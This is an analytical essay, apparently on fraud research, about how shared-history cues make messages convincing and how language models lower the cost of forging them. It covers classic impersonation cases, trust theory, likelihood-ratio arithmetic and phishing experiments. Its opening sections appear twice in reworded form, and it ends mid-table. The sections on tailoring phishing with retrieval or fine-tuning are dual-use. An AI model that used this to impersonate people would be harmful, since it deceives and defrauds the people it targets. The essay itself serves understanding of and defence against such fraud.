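# Shared history as proof of identity, and how language models can forge it

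## How people recognise each other by shared history

People who cannot see each other, or who have been apart for years, often identify each other by what they know and how they talk. A text message that opens with a childhood nickname seems genuine because few strangers would know it. Contextual familiarity is the impression that a sender shares history with the recipient, and it comes from the facts, relationships, manner and timing in a message. A familiarity cue is a detail that contributes to this impression, such as the nickname, a shared project or a habitual sign-off.

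Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now easily turn public data, an email archive or a chat log into details that suggest a shared history. The damage this does depends on why such details convince people and how many people besides the real sender could have produced them.

### Two returning husbands

In book 23 of the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has come home after twenty years and killed the suitors who were pestering his wife, Penelope, but she does not accept that he is her husband. Her old nurse tells her about the scar a boar's tusk left on him, but Penelope, who thinks a god killed the suitors, is still not convinced. In A. T. Murray's translation, she tells her son that she and her husband have "signs which we two alone know". Then, in the stranger's hearing, she orders the nurse to carry the bed out of the bedroom. Odysseus angrily asks who has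 moved it, because he built it himself around the stump of an olive tree still rooted in the ground. His answer convinces her, and she runs to him.

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Penelope tests Odysseus by ordering a maid to move their bed, which he had built with a rooted olive tree as one of its posts. An impostor who didn't know about the tree would have had no reason to object, and his silence would have given him away. A bank's secret question is a simpler version of the same test. Penelope had told her son that only she and Odysseus knew their secrets, but in Samuel Butler's 1900 translation she adds that one maid, who kept the bedroom doors, had also seen the bed. She still accepts the proof, and sensibly, but its strength depended partly on the maid having kept the secret.

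In 1556, a man arrived in Artigat, a village in the foothills of the Pyrenees, and said that he was Martin Guerre, a French peasant who had abandoned his wife, Bertrande de Rols, and their infant son eight years earlier. He was Arnaud du Tilh, a stranger who talked well and had a good memory. He lived as Bertrande's husband for more than three years and had a child with her. *The Refashioning of Martin Guerre* (Finlay, 1988) describes how Arnaud collected information about the marriage before he appeared, then used what he learned from each person who accepted him to convince the next. Martin's sisters welcomed him first. He then spent days in Bertrande's company before he shared her bed, which gave him time to learn more intimate details.

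When Martin Guerre's uncle took the impostor, Arnaud, to court, the judges questioned Arnaud closely about the past he claimed, checked his answers and found no contradictions. He was close to winning when the real Martin Guerre walked in on a wooden leg. The real husband remembered less about the marriage than Arnaud did, but the family decided the case when they saw the two men together and chose the newcomer. Arnaud was hanged in 1560.

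Historians disagree about whether Bertrande was fooled. Natalie Zemon Davis argues that she became Arnaud's accomplice, and that the village was partly deceived and partly went along with it. Finlay replies that the court heard 180 witnesses and that apparently none of them suggested complicity. He adds that she and Martin had been intimate for a few months at most, which is little to recognise a man by. The record seems to favour Finlay, but Davis's reading is a useful warning that someone who wants the absent person back, or who simply wants to get on with the day, may treat a familiar detail as permission to stop wondering.

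### Four kinds of familiarity cue

Arnaud had to get four things right, and a forged email has to get the same four right.

Facts are the most obvious evidence of shared history, such as the olive tree Odysseus built his bed around, the name of a hotel, an invoice number, or what somebody ordered at lunch. An impostor who has learned a fact can repeat it as accurately as someone who remembers it, and often more accurately. When the real Martin Guerre came home, he answered some questions about his own past less well than the man who had impersonated him.

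Relationships, meaning who knows whom, who reports to whom and who may ask what of whom, make a request seem normal. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected comments on personalised phishing messages written by language models, and one participant said a request for photos "sounded like a genuine favor from a colleague". That message relied on a colleague's right to ask, which is easy to guess from an organisation chart. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a review of fraud by text message, separately lists a closely related tactic called contextualization, in which the attacker poses as a member of a group to which the victim belongs.

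Manner of writing covers vocabulary, punctuation, jokes, the usual length of a message and the way it ends. Few people could list a friend's writing habits, but most notice when the friend departs from them. Much of the older advice about fraud concerned cruder signs. *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, a study of susceptibility to phishing, summarises earlier research in which official domains raised trust and misspellings raised suspicion. Bad spelling can reveal a careless fraudster, but good spelling doesn't show which competent writer wrote the message. Manner also includes the choice of channel, since people have habits about when they email and when they text. In *Engineered Persuasion*, a mismatched channel generally made a message less convincing.

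Timing is how well a message fits what is going on in the recipient's life, such as a reply that comes a day after the question or a hotel bill that arrives during the trip. Arnaud arrived late enough that people no longer remembered faces clearly. Urgency is different, though people often confuse it with timing. Among the comments in *Engineered Persuasion* that treated urgency or pressure as clearly good or bad for a message's credibility, 52.4% were favourable. One participant said a 48-hour deadline "got me thinking", while another asked why there should be any pressure at all. A deadline is a familiarity cue only if the recipient already expects it.

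### Why the cues convince

Conversation depends on shared history. The psychologist Herbert Clark, who developed the idea with Catherine Marshall around 1981 and set it out at length in *Using Language* (1996), used the term "common ground" for the knowledge, beliefs and suppositions that two people take themselves to share. Some common ground is communal and comes from belonging to the same town or profession, and some is personal and comes from things the two have done or witnessed together. Speakers rely on it all the time. For example, "Same place as Tuesday?" makes sense only to someone who knows which place the speaker means.

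Strictly, the speaker needs to know that the listener knows which place is meant, that the listener knows that the speaker knows it, and so on without end. Nobody does this, and Clark and Marshall proposed that people instead look for evidence that they were both present at the thing in question, and assume the rest.

This explains much of the power of a passing reference. The message "same place as Tuesday?" feels intimate because the recipient supplies the restaurant, the company and the conversation from memory. An impostor needs to know only that the two people met on Tuesday. Clark was describing people who cooperate, and they can safely infer a shared past from a reference that works. The inference is no longer safe once outsiders can find out about that past.

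A second account, the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, concerns when people think to check at all. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine argues that people believe others unless something triggers suspicion, and that until then the possibility of deception doesn't occur to them. Levine considers this default good on the whole, because most people are mostly honest and communication would break down without it. The usual lie-detection experiments don't show the effect because they tell participants to look for lies. In the hundreds of such experiments described in Levine's *When to believe lies*, participants sorted true statements from false ones with about 54% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Levine's *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021) uses a better comparison, the research assistants whom psychologists routinely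 plant among their subjects. The assistants pose as fellow subjects, and the real subjects almost never suspect it, so Levine puts accuracy there at "near zero, not 54%".

On this account, a familiarity cue is evidence that the sender is genuine, and it also removes the oddness that would have made the recipient look for evidence. Levine argues that people catch lies fairly well when they can compare what someone tells them with what they already know. When a message appears to come from a friend, what the recipient already knows is the shared history, so if an impostor has that history too, the recipient loses the best way to check.

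Critics of the theory include Street, who proposes an "adaptive lie detector" instead of a fixed default. In this account, people who lack good evidence make a reasonable guess from context, and they usually guess "true" because most statements are true. Other work finds that people are too sceptical online. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis with more than 190,000 participants, in which people rejected true information more often than they accepted falsehoods. I would not rely on that result here.

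## How people recognise each other by shared history

People who cannot see each other, or who have been apart for years, often identify each other by what they know and how they talk. A text message that opens with a childhood nickname seems genuine because few strangers would know it. Contextual familiarity is the impression that a sender shares history with the recipient. It comes from the facts, relationships, manner and timing in a message. A familiarity cue is one detail that contributes to this impression, such as the nickname, a shared project or a habitual sign-off.

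Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make it very easy to turn public data, an email archive or a chat log into details of a shared history. The damage depends on why such details ever convinced anyone and how many people besides the real sender could have produced them, questions that are much older than computers.

### Two returning husbands

At the start of book 23 of the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has come home after twenty years and killed the suitors who were pestering his wife, Penelope. She thinks a god killed them, and she does not accept that the stranger is her husband even when her old nurse reports seeing the scar a boar's tusk once left on him. In A. T. Murray's translation, she tells her son that she and her husband have "signs which we two alone know". Then, where Odysseus can hear, she orders the nurse to carry the bed out of the bedroom.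 Odysseus angrily asks who has moved it, because he built it himself around the stump of an olive tree still rooted in the ground. Penelope recognises the sign and runs to him.

Penelope tests Odysseus without asking him a question. She orders their bed moved, and an impostor who didn't know it was built around a rooted olive tree would have no reason to object, so his silence would give him away. A bank's secret question is a simpler form of the same test. The secret was slightly less private than Penelope had told her son, because in Samuel Butler's translation of Homer's *Odyssey* (1900) she adds that the maid who kept the bedroom doors had also seen the bed. Penelope reasonably accepts the proof, but it also depended on the maid having told no one.

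Martin Guerre was a French peasant who abandoned his wife, Bertrande de Rols, and their infant son. Eight years later, in 1556, a stranger named Arnaud du Tilh arrived in their village, Artigat, in the foothills of the Pyrenees, and claimed to be Martin. Arnaud was a quick talker with a good memory. He lived as Bertrande's husband for more than three years and had a child with her. *The Refashioning of Martin Guerre* (Finlay, 1988) describes how he did it. Arnaud collected information about the marriage before he showed himself. Martin's sisters welcomed him first, and he then spent days with Bertrande before he shared her bed, which gave him time to learn more intimate details. Each person who accepted him gave him information he could use to convince the next.

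When the case reached the high court at Toulouse, the judges questioned Arnaud closely about his past, checked his answers and found no contradictions. He was close to winning when the real Martin Guerre appeared, with a wooden leg. The judges asked the newcomer about the marriage, and he remembered less of it than the impostor did. The family decided the case when they saw the two men together and chose the man with the wooden leg. Arnaud was hanged in 1560.

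Historians disagree about whether Arnaud fooled Bertrande. Natalie Zemon Davis holds that she became his accomplice, and that the rest of the village was partly fooled and partly went along with him. Finlay replies that apparently none of the 180 witnesses the court heard suggested complicity, and that Bertrande and Martin had been intimate for a few months at most, which gave her little to recognise him by. The record seems to favour Finlay, but Davis's reading is a useful warning that someone who wants the absent person back, or simply wants to get on with the day, may accept a familiar detail and stop wondering.

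### Four kinds of familiarity cue

Arnaud had to get four things right, and a forged email has to get the same four right.

The most obvious evidence of shared history is facts, such as the olive tree in Odysseus's bed, the name of a hotel, an invoice number, or what somebody ordered at lunch. Facts can be copied perfectly, so an impostor who has learned a date can give it as accurately as someone who remembers it, and often more accurately. Martin Guerre's impostor knew some details of Martin's life better than Martin did.

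Relationships, meaning who knows whom, who reports to whom and who may ask what of whom, make a request seem normal. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a participant commenting on personalised phishing messages written by language models said that a request for photos "sounded like a genuine favor from a colleague". The cue there is the colleague's right to ask, which an outsider can often guess from an organisation chart. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a review of fraud by text message, separately lists a related tactic called contextualization, in which the attacker poses as a member of a group the victim belongs to.

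Manner of writing covers vocabulary, punctuation, jokes, the usual length of a message and the way it ends. Most people notice when a friend departs from their usual habits, though few could list them. Much of the older advice about fraud concerned cruder signs. *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, a study of susceptibility to phishing, summarises earlier research in which official domains raised trust and misspellings raised suspicion. Bad spelling can expose a careless fraudster, but good spelling doesn't help a reader tell one competent writer from another. Manner also includes the channel, since people have habits about when they email and when they text. In *Engineered Persuasion*, a mismatched channel generally made a message less convincing.

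Timing is how well a message fits what is going on in the recipient's life, such as a reply that comes a day after the question or a hotel bill that arrives during the trip. Arnaud arrived late enough for people's memories of faces to have blurred. Urgency is different from timing, though people often confuse the two. Among the comments in *Engineered Persuasion* that treated urgency or pressure as clearly good or bad for a message's credibility, 52.4% were favourable and 47.6% unfavourable. One participant wrote that a 48-hour deadline "got me thinking", while another asked why there should be any pressure at all. A deadline is a familiarity cue only when the recipient already expects it.

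### Why the cues convince

Conversation depends on shared history. The psychologist Herbert Clark used the term common ground for the knowledge, beliefs and suppositions that two people think they share. He developed the idea with Catherine Marshall around 1981 and set it out at length in *Using Language* (1996). Some common ground is communal and comes from belonging to the same town or profession, and some is personal and comes from things the two people have done or witnessed together. If one friend asks another "Same place as Tuesday?", only someone who knows where they met on Tuesday would understand the question.

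Strictly, the speaker needs to know that the listener knows which place the speaker means, that the listener knows that the speaker knows this, and so on without end. Nobody works through all of this. Clark and Marshall argued that people instead look for evidence that both of them were present at the thing in question, and assume the rest.

This explains much of the power of a passing reference. The recipient of "same place as Tuesday?" supplies the restaurant, the company and the conversation from memory, and the message feels intimate because the recipient did the remembering. An impostor needs to know only that the two met somewhere on Tuesday. Clark was describing people who cooperate, and they can safely infer a shared past from a reference that works. The inference is no longer safe once outsiders can learn about that past.

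The communication researcher Timothy Levine writes in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that people believe others unless something triggers suspicion, and that until then they don't even think of deception. Levine considers this good on the whole, since most people are mostly honest and communication would break down without it. Ordinary lie-detection experiments miss the effect because asking participants to sort true statements from false ones puts the idea of lying into their heads. In the hundreds of such studies that Levine describes in *When to believe lies*, participants got about 54% right, where guessing would give 50%. Levine (2021) offers a better comparison in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*. Psychologists routinely have research assistants pose as fellow subjects in experiments, and the real subjects almost never suspect it. Levine writes that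 accuracy in these cases is "near zero, not 54%".

On this account, a familiarity cue is evidence that the sender is genuine, and it also removes the oddness that would have made the recipient look for evidence. Levine argues that people catch lies fairly well when they can compare what someone tells them with what they already know. A recipient would check a friend's message against their shared history, so an impostor who has that history takes away the recipient's best means of checking.

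Street disputes Levine's theory and proposes an "adaptive lie detector" in place of a fixed default. In this account, people who lack good evidence make a reasonable guess from context, and they usually guess "true" because most statements are. Other work finds that people online are, if anything, too sceptical. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis with more than 190,000 participants, in which people rejected true information more often than they accepted falsehoods. That result probably does not carry over to a message from a friend, because participants in such research are asked to judge public claims, and being asked is the sort of trigger Levine has in mind. Street's objection is harder to dismiss, but the two accounts have similar implications here, because honesty is also the sensible guess when a message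 is familiar.

Familiarity also persuades because it used to be hard to fake. The economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta set out the general idea in a chapter called "Trust in Signs". People can't see trustworthiness, so they rely on signs of it and then have to judge whether to trust the signs. Karen Cook, introducing the volume *Trust in Society*, notes that Bacharach and Gambetta treat this "secondary problem of trust" as the central one. A sign deserves trust when honest people can show it with little effort or risk and impostors cannot. In an example from Gambetta's work with Heather Hamill on taxi drivers, quoted by Farnam Street (2019), savvy drivers pick up passengers only at well-lit corners. A robber can wait there too, but at a higher risk that a witness or a camera will record him. Similarly, a friend knows about last Tuesday's lunch from having been there,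 while a stranger would once have had to follow somebody to the restaurant to find out.

*Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) turns Gambetta's scheme into a game between a mimic, who lacks some hidden property, and a target, who cares about it. One result looks reassuring. If checks are at least moderately accurate, mimicry may stay rare even when the stakes are high, and its rate depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, not on what the mimics want. In a simplified version, a target loses c by making a check, which catches a mimic with probability d, and loses L to an uncaught mimic. Checking is then worthwhile only while the share of mimics exceeds c/(dL). Targets all check when the share is above that level and stop when it falls below, which makes mimicry worthwhile again. So the share settles around c/(dL), which doesn't depend on the mimic's payoffs.

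But the balance requires a mimic with something to lose. Suppose a mimic gains G by succeeding and loses P if exposed, and each check exposes the mimic with probability d. Even constant checking then deters only when dP is greater than (1 − d)G. If the check works 60% of the time, P must exceed two thirds of G. A taxi robber may well face a loss that large. Someone who sends email from another country under a false name risks almost nothing, so a fairly good check will reduce successes without discouraging attempts.

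### How much a cue proves

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a cue as evidence. It is how many times more often the cue appears in genuine messages than in forged ones, so a ratio of 1 means the cue doesn't help tell them apart.

In an invented example, a friend mentions last Tuesday's lunch in 30% of messages, and a stranger guesses it in 0.01%. The friend's messages are 0.30/0.0001, or 3,000, times as likely to mention the lunch, so the recipient has little reason to worry. If 5% of impostors have the chat log and mention the lunch as often as the friend would, while the other 95% still have to guess, forged messages mention it at a rate of 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.0001, or about 1.5%. The ratio then falls to about 20.

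In general, let g be the rate at which the genuine sender uses the cue, s the rate at which an uninformed stranger hits on it, and a the share of impostors who hold the record and use the cue as the genuine sender would. Then

ratio = g / (a·g + (1 − a)·s)

The denominator is never less than a·g, so the ratio can never exceed 1/a, however obscure the detail is. If one impostor in twenty can look the detail up, the ratio is only 20, even if no stranger would ever guess it.

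Under Bayes' rule, the recipient multiplies their prior odds by the ratio to get the updated odds. The last column below assumes a message that would otherwise seem as likely to be forged as genuine, such as an unexpected request for money from a new number.

| Share of impostors who hold and use the log | Ratio for the lunch | Upper bound, 1/a | Chance that the message is forged |
|---|---|---|---|
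| 0 | 3,000 | none | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 750 | 1,000 | 0.13% |
| 1% | 97 | 100 | 1% |
| 5% | 19.9 | 20 | 4.8% |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 33% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Several details are no stronger evidence than one if the same impostors could look them all up, though people tend to feel that together they settle the matter. Suppose that the message also mentions a birthday present, with the same frequencies as the lunch. The ratio for the pair is still 20, because the impostors who can look up the lunch can look up the present in the same log. A tenth detail from that log would not change the ratio either. Multiplying the two ratios, which gives nearly 400, would be right if different impostors had got hold of different details.

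The ratio can also fall well below the bound, because impostors may bring up a shared memory more often than the real person would. If impostors who have the log mention the lunch every time, the ratio drops to about 6. It can even fall below 1, as it did at Toulouse, where the impostor had prepared and the real husband had forgotten.

In practice nobody knows a, so recipients judge by experience. Most people gained that experience over years when strangers never knew about the lunch.

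### What a language model adds

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train it further to follow instructions and answer questions.

A language model's predictions depend on everything in its input. If a user includes a year of correspondence with a request, names, dates and turns of phrase from those letters become likely in the reply. The input has a maximum size, so for a large archive a search program first picks out the passages relevant to the request, a step called retrieval. The other method is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on chosen examples, here one person's messages, so that it keeps the person's manner without samples in the input. Facts and relationships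 come mostly from the documents, manner from the samples, and timing from the dates in the thread. Experimenters measured in 2025 and 2026 how well the result convinces people who know the person.

A model cannot retrieve what nobody wrote down. Penelope's test of Odysseus, which relied on his knowing how their bed was built, would still work if she had never described the bed in writing. Models also make things up. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) begins with students who used references that did not exist. An invented shared memory ought to make the recipient suspicious, though someone who vaguely remembers the event may fill in the missing details.

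The main change in the formula is to *a*, the share of impostors who both hold the record and use it. Until recently, few who held a record used it, because a thief with ten thousand stolen mailboxes could not read them all. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5% of impostors held the record but only one in fifty of those studied it. Then *a* was 0.1% and the lunch was worth 750. Once software does the reading, *a* rises towards 5% without any further theft, and the lunch is worth 20.

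### Phishing and its main forms

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get a click, a password or a payment. Bulk phishing sends the same message to thousands of people, and the only familiar thing in it is a well-known brand. Phishing by text message is called smishing. Spear phishing is tailored to one recipient, often using public information such as a job title, a conference programme or a colleague's name.

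*Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* separates personalization, which uses personal information to build trust, from impersonation, which borrows an identity such as a bank's. It links impersonation to three psychological factors (authority, respect and trust) and personalization to eighteen, including opposites such as laziness and conscientiousness, or vigilance and negligence. The list classifies these factors without measuring their effects, but it suggests that people of very different temperaments may be vulnerable to a message containing their own details.

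Business email compromise uses a real or faked business identity to redirect payments or obtain data. Typically, the criminal claims that a supplier's bank details have changed shortly before an invoice is due, so the fraud relies more on relationship and timing than on any secret. The criminal may have only a lookalike email address and a guess about who pays the bills.

In an account takeover, an attacker gains control of someone's real email or chat account, usually with its message history, so a is close to 1 for everything in that history. Lateral phishing is phishing sent from such an account to the owner's contacts, who see the right name and address because both are genuine. In thread hijacking, the attacker adds a fraudulent reply to a genuine earlier conversation. The recipient scrolls up, finds their own words and takes them as confirmation, although the ratio for those words is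 1.

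## Forging familiarity by hand, 2005 to 2021

Researchers began measuring how much a single familiarity cue helps a phisher almost two decades before language models could write a convincing email. They usually sent harmless phishing messages to people who did not know about the test and counted how many fell for them.

### A friend's name at Indiana University

In April 2005, researchers at Indiana University sent several hundred of its students an email that appeared to come from a friend. In *Social Phishing* (2005), Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues explain that they first used a simple program to copy public pages from social network sites, which gave them a database of tens of thousands of friendships. They matched the names against the university's address book so that every target would be a student there, and picked people aged 18 to 24 who had published a lot about themselves.

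Forging a sender's address, known as spoofing, was easy because the servers that relay email did not check it. Each of 487 students got an email under a friend's name and address, with a link to a site that asked for their university username and password. The site's web address was clearly not the university's. A control group of 94 other students got the same email from an invented person with a university address. The site checked each password against the university's login system, and the researchers stored none of them.

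In the control group, 15 of the 94 students (16%) entered a valid password, compared with 349 of the 487 (72%) whose message appeared to come from a friend. Seventy percent of the successful logins came in the first twelve hours. After each login the site falsely reported that its server was overloaded, and some students came back and entered their passwords many more times, even though the browser showed the wrong address. Levine's theory would predict this, since a friend's name gave them no reason to start checking.

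Both groups read the same message, which did not imitate anyone's style, so the gap between them comes from the sender's identity. The gap measures the effect of one relationship cue, which any stranger could have collected from public pages.

The size of the gap is less certain, because the control group had only 94 students and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about three to seven. The control message was also somewhat familiar, since the invented sender had a university address and the link displayed the university's domain name. Jagatic and colleagues suggest that this may explain why as many as 16% complied. A sender with no tie to the university would probably have persuaded fewer students, which would have made the friend's advantage look larger. No group got the message from somebody they knew but were not friends with, such as a lecturer, so the experiment cannot separate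 the effect of friendship from that of recognising a name.

Shared history may not be necessary for a result like this. Jagatic and colleagues compare their figure with a test at the West Point military academy, where 80% of 400 cadets followed a link about their grade report from a fictitious colonel. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because following a link is a smaller step than entering a password. But the cadets had never met the colonel, and presumably his rank and their interest in their grades persuaded them.

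The apparent friend's sex also mattered for men, who gave up their passwords 68% of the time when the friend was a woman and 53% when the friend was a man. For women the difference was negligible (76% and 78%). None of the 17 science students in the control group fell for the message, but 77 of the 96 science students who heard from a "friend" did. Students of computing and related subjects were fooled least often, though 36% of them still entered a password when the message seemed to come from a friend.

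The researchers also tried to add more context by sending a message that a friend appeared to have forwarded from a group of friends. Because of a programming error, students instead received a message that they had supposedly written to somebody else. Even so, 139 of 260 (53%) entered a valid password. The error means the trial can't show whether the added context worked, but the result suggests that people give a message little scrutiny when they recognize the names in it.

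Afterwards the researchers told everyone what had happened and opened a blog for comments, where nobody admitted to having been fooled. The published version of *Social Phishing* reports that many students believed the researchers had broken into their email accounts, because they could see no other way for a stranger to have sent those messages. Others assumed that the researchers had read their address books. In terms of the likelihood ratio, these students thought that almost no impostor could know who their friends were, even though they had published that information themselves, and so gave a friend's name far more weight than it deserved.

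### A correct username and an invented party

A friend's name worked very well, but a correct personal detail does not always help. In *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz tested one such detail on eBay, which the paper calls "rOnl". eBay told its users that a message containing their registered name was genuine. To forge such a message, an attacker has to match a username to an email address, which eBay did not publish. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz wrote to 93 sellers through the site, and 44 replied from their ordinary email, which revealed their addresses. An automated web search produced another 237 pairs of usernames and addresses, though some may have been wrong.

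The researchers then sent the sellers a message that looked like a buyer's question about shipping, with a spoofed sender. To answer, a seller had to click a button and log in. The button always led to the real eBay, even when the researchers had made its address look suspicious. Answers reached the researchers through eBay's own message system, so they didn't need to see a password to know that a seller had logged in.

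About 11% of sellers (±3 points) answered through the suspicious-looking link within 24 hours. Leaving out the seller's name and username made no significant difference. eBay included these details as a mark of authenticity, but people did not look at them. If people don't notice when a cue is missing, it doesn't protect them, even if its likelihood ratio is excellent, and an attacker gains nothing by forging it.

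That result applies only to messages with normal-looking links, because Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz never tried leaving the username out of a message with a suspicious link. Sellers also expect strangers to ask about things like postage, so a username may have added little.

Students in a German experiment supplied much of the missing shared history themselves. For *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility* (2017), Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth recruited 1,255 people, nearly all students, for what they described as a survey of internet habits. In January 2014, a week after New Year, each person received a message from an invented sender, with a link to pictures from a New Year's Eve party that had not taken place. The senders had some of the most common German first names and surnames. The click rate, the share of people sent the message who clicked the link, was 20% by email (194 of 975)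 and 42.5% on Facebook (119 of 280).

In a follow-up questionnaire, 117 people who said they had clicked explained why. The most common reason was curiosity (34%), mostly among people who knew that the pictures were not meant for them. Another 27% said that the message fitted their situation. One wrote, "I thought these were the pictures from the company's celebration". Some wanted to find out what was going on (18%). The senders had common names, so some recipients were likely to know someone with the same name, and 16% thought they knew the sender, including one who had a friend called Sabrina.

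Among the 502 who said they had not clicked, about half gave the unknown sender as a reason, and 39% said that the message did not fit how they had spent New Year's Eve. So checking whether the message fit their current lives led some people to click and protected others, including some who had spent the evening alone.

These reasons come from only some of the people who clicked. The server recorded clicks from 313 participants, a quarter of the total, but only 16% of those who answered the questionnaire said they had clicked. Some had forgotten and others may not have wanted to say, like the silent victims at Indiana. The difference between Facebook and email is also hard to interpret, because Benenson and colleagues recruited the two groups separately and at different universities.

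An earlier test by members of the same group had a very different result, with 56% clicking by email and 38% on Facebook. Benenson and colleagues suspect that the email figure was higher because the message greeted people by their first name. They may be right, but the earlier test also ran in summer, with pictures from a party "last week" and a smaller, mostly male group, and the eBay experiment found no benefit from a name. I would treat the effect of a first name as unsettled on this evidence, so fit with the recipient's life is the better supported explanation for clicking.

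### Premise alignment

The US standards institute NIST has turned that fit into a score. Organisations that send their staff test phishing emails often judge them by the click rate, which is misleading if one month's email was much more plausible than the next month's. The Phish Scale, first published by NIST researchers in 2019, rates how hard an email is to recognise as phishing. *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) sets out the method.

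Half of the rating counts visible warning signs, such as misspellings, a hidden link or a missing signature. Up to 8 counts as few, 9 to 14 as some, and 15 or more as many. The other half is premise alignment, which is how closely the email's story matches the work of the person or group receiving it. Somebody who knows the recipients gives an even score from 0 to 8 on each of five points:

- whether the email mimics a real workplace process
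- whether it is relevant to the recipients' jobs
- whether it fits current events inside or outside the workplace
- whether ignoring it seems to carry a risk
- whether the recipients have had training or warnings about this sort of email

The rating is the sum of the first four scores minus the fifth, so it ranges from −8 to 32. Ratings up to 10 indicate weak alignment, 11 to 17 medium, and 18 or higher strong.

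An invented email about an overdue invoice might score 8, 8, 2 and 6 on the first four points when sent to an accounts department. Subtracting 4 for some staff training gives a rating of 20, which is strong. The same email sent to a chemistry laboratory might score 0, 0, 2 and 4, and with the same training its rating would be 2. If the email has few warning signs, the scale rates it "very difficult" to detect in accounts and "moderately difficult" in the laboratory.

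Dawkins and Jacobs write that a strongly aligned email is close to spear phishing. An attacker can come close to this knowing only a person's job title, which is enough to guess that they handle invoices. Premise alignment therefore covers contextual familiarity that takes little research, but it does not account for a shared joke or a friend's way of signing off. The scores are also one person's judgement, and they produce a category of difficulty rather than a predicted click rate.

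Good alignment is hard to defend against because it also makes genuine work email look genuine. Benenson and colleagues point out that a clerk who processes invoices all day cannot treat each one as a threat without delaying the real ones.

### Phishing from a colleague's real account

In the experiments so far, researchers played the attacker. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) examined what criminals did with much better material. It covered 113 million emails sent between April and October 2018 from employee accounts at 92 organisations, all customers of the security company Barracuda Networks that had agreed to the research. Attackers had sent 1,902 lateral phishing messages from 154 hijacked accounts at 33 of the organisations. Of the organisations that the researchers picked at random, 14% had at least one such incident in the seven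 months.

These attackers had the genuine name and address, which the Indiana researchers had to fake, and they usually got the timing right too. Of the 180 phishing incidents studied, 98% fell on a weekday. If the owner had been using the account, most of the phishing went out at hours when the owner normally sent email.

Ho and colleagues could not see directly who had fallen for a message, so they counted a success when an employee received phishing from a hijacked account and that employee's own account soon afterwards sent out closely matching phishing. By this measure, 17 of the 154 attackers (11%) took over at least 23 more accounts between them. The median was one new account for every 542 colleagues contacted, and the best attacker's rate was one for every 26.

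That is far below 72%. Part of the difference comes from the measurement, which misses every victim whose account the attacker did not use for more phishing. Part probably comes from who received the messages. Only 44 attackers wrote to a large share of the people the account's owner had recently emailed. Another 63 wrote mostly to outsiders with no close connection to the owner, and 39 wrote to much of the owner's organisation. An email from an unknown colleague in another department is more like what the Indiana control group received than a message from a friend.

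The attackers also made little use of the correspondence in the hijacked mailboxes. Only 13 of the 180 incidents (7%) involved a message whose subject was specific to the organisation or the recipient, such as a company's 25th anniversary in the right year. Just three addressed the recipient by name. Most of the rest were about a shared document or a problem with the recipient's account, and could have gone to any firm. Ho and colleagues found that all the phishing messages in the collection together used 444 common English words, whereas 1,000 ordinary emails from the same organisations used 2,516.

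The true share of tailored attacks may be higher, because the researchers learned of incidents from user reports and from a detector that relied partly on how many people received a message. A careful message to one person could escape both.

Some attackers did put in effort after sending. Recipients wrote back to 107 of them, often to ask whether the email was real, and 27 replied with reassurance. Some confirmed that they had sent it, while others described the supposed document and said it was safe to open. Recipients who asked by replying were asking the impostor, whereas a separate-channel check (confirming by a route the message did not supply, such as a known phone number) would have reached the account's owner. Thirty attackers also deleted traces of the phishing within 30 seconds so that the owner would not notice.

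So these criminals would spend time on a person who had already shown interest, but seldom on writing a message to someone who might ignore it. Ho and colleagues suggest that plain messages may have worked well enough, and that writing better ones would not have been worth the effort.

### Why tailoring did not pay

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) modeled an attacker's reward as the number of people attacked, times the share who succumb (the yield), times the average value taken from each victim. In a scalable attack, such as bulk phishing, doubling the number of targets much less than doubles the cost. In a non-scalable attack, every target takes work, so the cost doubles.

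Herley illustrates the difference with a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, it also cost $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who spends an hour on each target at the minimum wage can reach 386 people, so the mass attacker reaches about 900,000 times as many. To earn as much from victims of equal value, the targeted attacker would need a yield about 900,000 times higher, far more than the 4.5-fold improvement from Indiana.

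Handmade attacks can infect fewer computers than mass spam even if every one of them succeeds. In one greeting-card spam campaign that Herley cites, 3.8 messages in a million led to an infected computer. At that rate, 350 million messages would infect about 1,330 computers, while 386 handmade attacks could infect at most 386.

A mass attacker could not afford to personalise messages by hand. Each message in the $2,800 campaign brought in less than a thousandth of a cent, so multiplying the yield by 4.5 would justify spending only two or three thousandths of a cent more on each. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) makes the same point about security questions. Knowing the name of somebody's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth.

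Targeted attackers therefore need victims worth much more than the average, and a way to identify them. Herley notes that wealth is concentrated enough to suit these attackers, since only 1.8% of people in the United States have more than the average. On this view, the other 98% are poor prospects for handmade fraud, which is why many people who neglected their security escaped harm.

For a single target the condition is

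p × G > c

where p is the probability that the tailored attack succeeds, G is the gain if it does, and c is the cost of the labour. Tailoring also has to beat the alternative of sending that person a generic message, which costs almost nothing.

In an invented example, a generic message succeeds 2% of the time. An hour of research and writing costs $15 and raises this to 9%, the same 4.5-fold increase as at Indiana.

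| Target | Gain if it works | Expected profit, generic | Expected profit, tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
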